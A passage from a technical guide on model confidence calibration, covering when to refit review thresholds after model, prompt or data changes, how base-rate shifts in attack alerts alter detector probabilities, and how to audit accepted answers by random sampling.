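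An evaluation should measure how many of the flagged answers are wrong and, separately, how many answers the repair corrects and how many it breaks. Where tests exist, a team can reduce the number of broken answers by keeping the original program whenever the repaired version fails a test that the original passed.

### When to refit the thresholds

A correction describes one model in one setting, and any of the changes in the table can make it wrong.

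| Change | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| New model version | The same stated confidence goes with a different accuracy |
| New prompt or answer format | The model states higher or lower figures for the same answers |
| New sampling temperature | Agreement among repeated answers rises or falls |
| New data source, language or type of attack | Answers are harder or easier than those used for fitting |
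| New answer key or scoring rule | Different answers count as right |
| New cost of a check or an error | The review threshold moves, but the correction still holds |

Calibration also depends on the share of attacks among the alerts. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' main scenario and 5.9% in the second. Suppose a detector's probabilities are calibrated on the main scenario, and attack alerts and harmless alerts each look the same in both scenarios. An alert with a 50% probability of being an attack in the main scenario would have only a 22% probability in the second.

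Some changes come without notice, such as a provider's update to a hosted model. A sudden shift in average confidence or in the share of answers sent for review may be a sign of such a change, but it can have other causes. Li advises checking how often ordinary traffic leads to escalation before treating a high rate as evidence of an attack. Li also recommends refitting when the data drift instead of at fixed intervals.

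The most direct test is to check a random sample of the accepted answers. Otherwise, the team sees errors only among the answers it already distrusted. With a threshold of 0.875, at most 12.5% of the accepted answers should be wrong if the corrected confidence is accurate. A random sample of 100 would then contain 22 or more errors less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for such a result. If it occurs, it is safer to check the answers the team would normally accept until the correction has been refitted.
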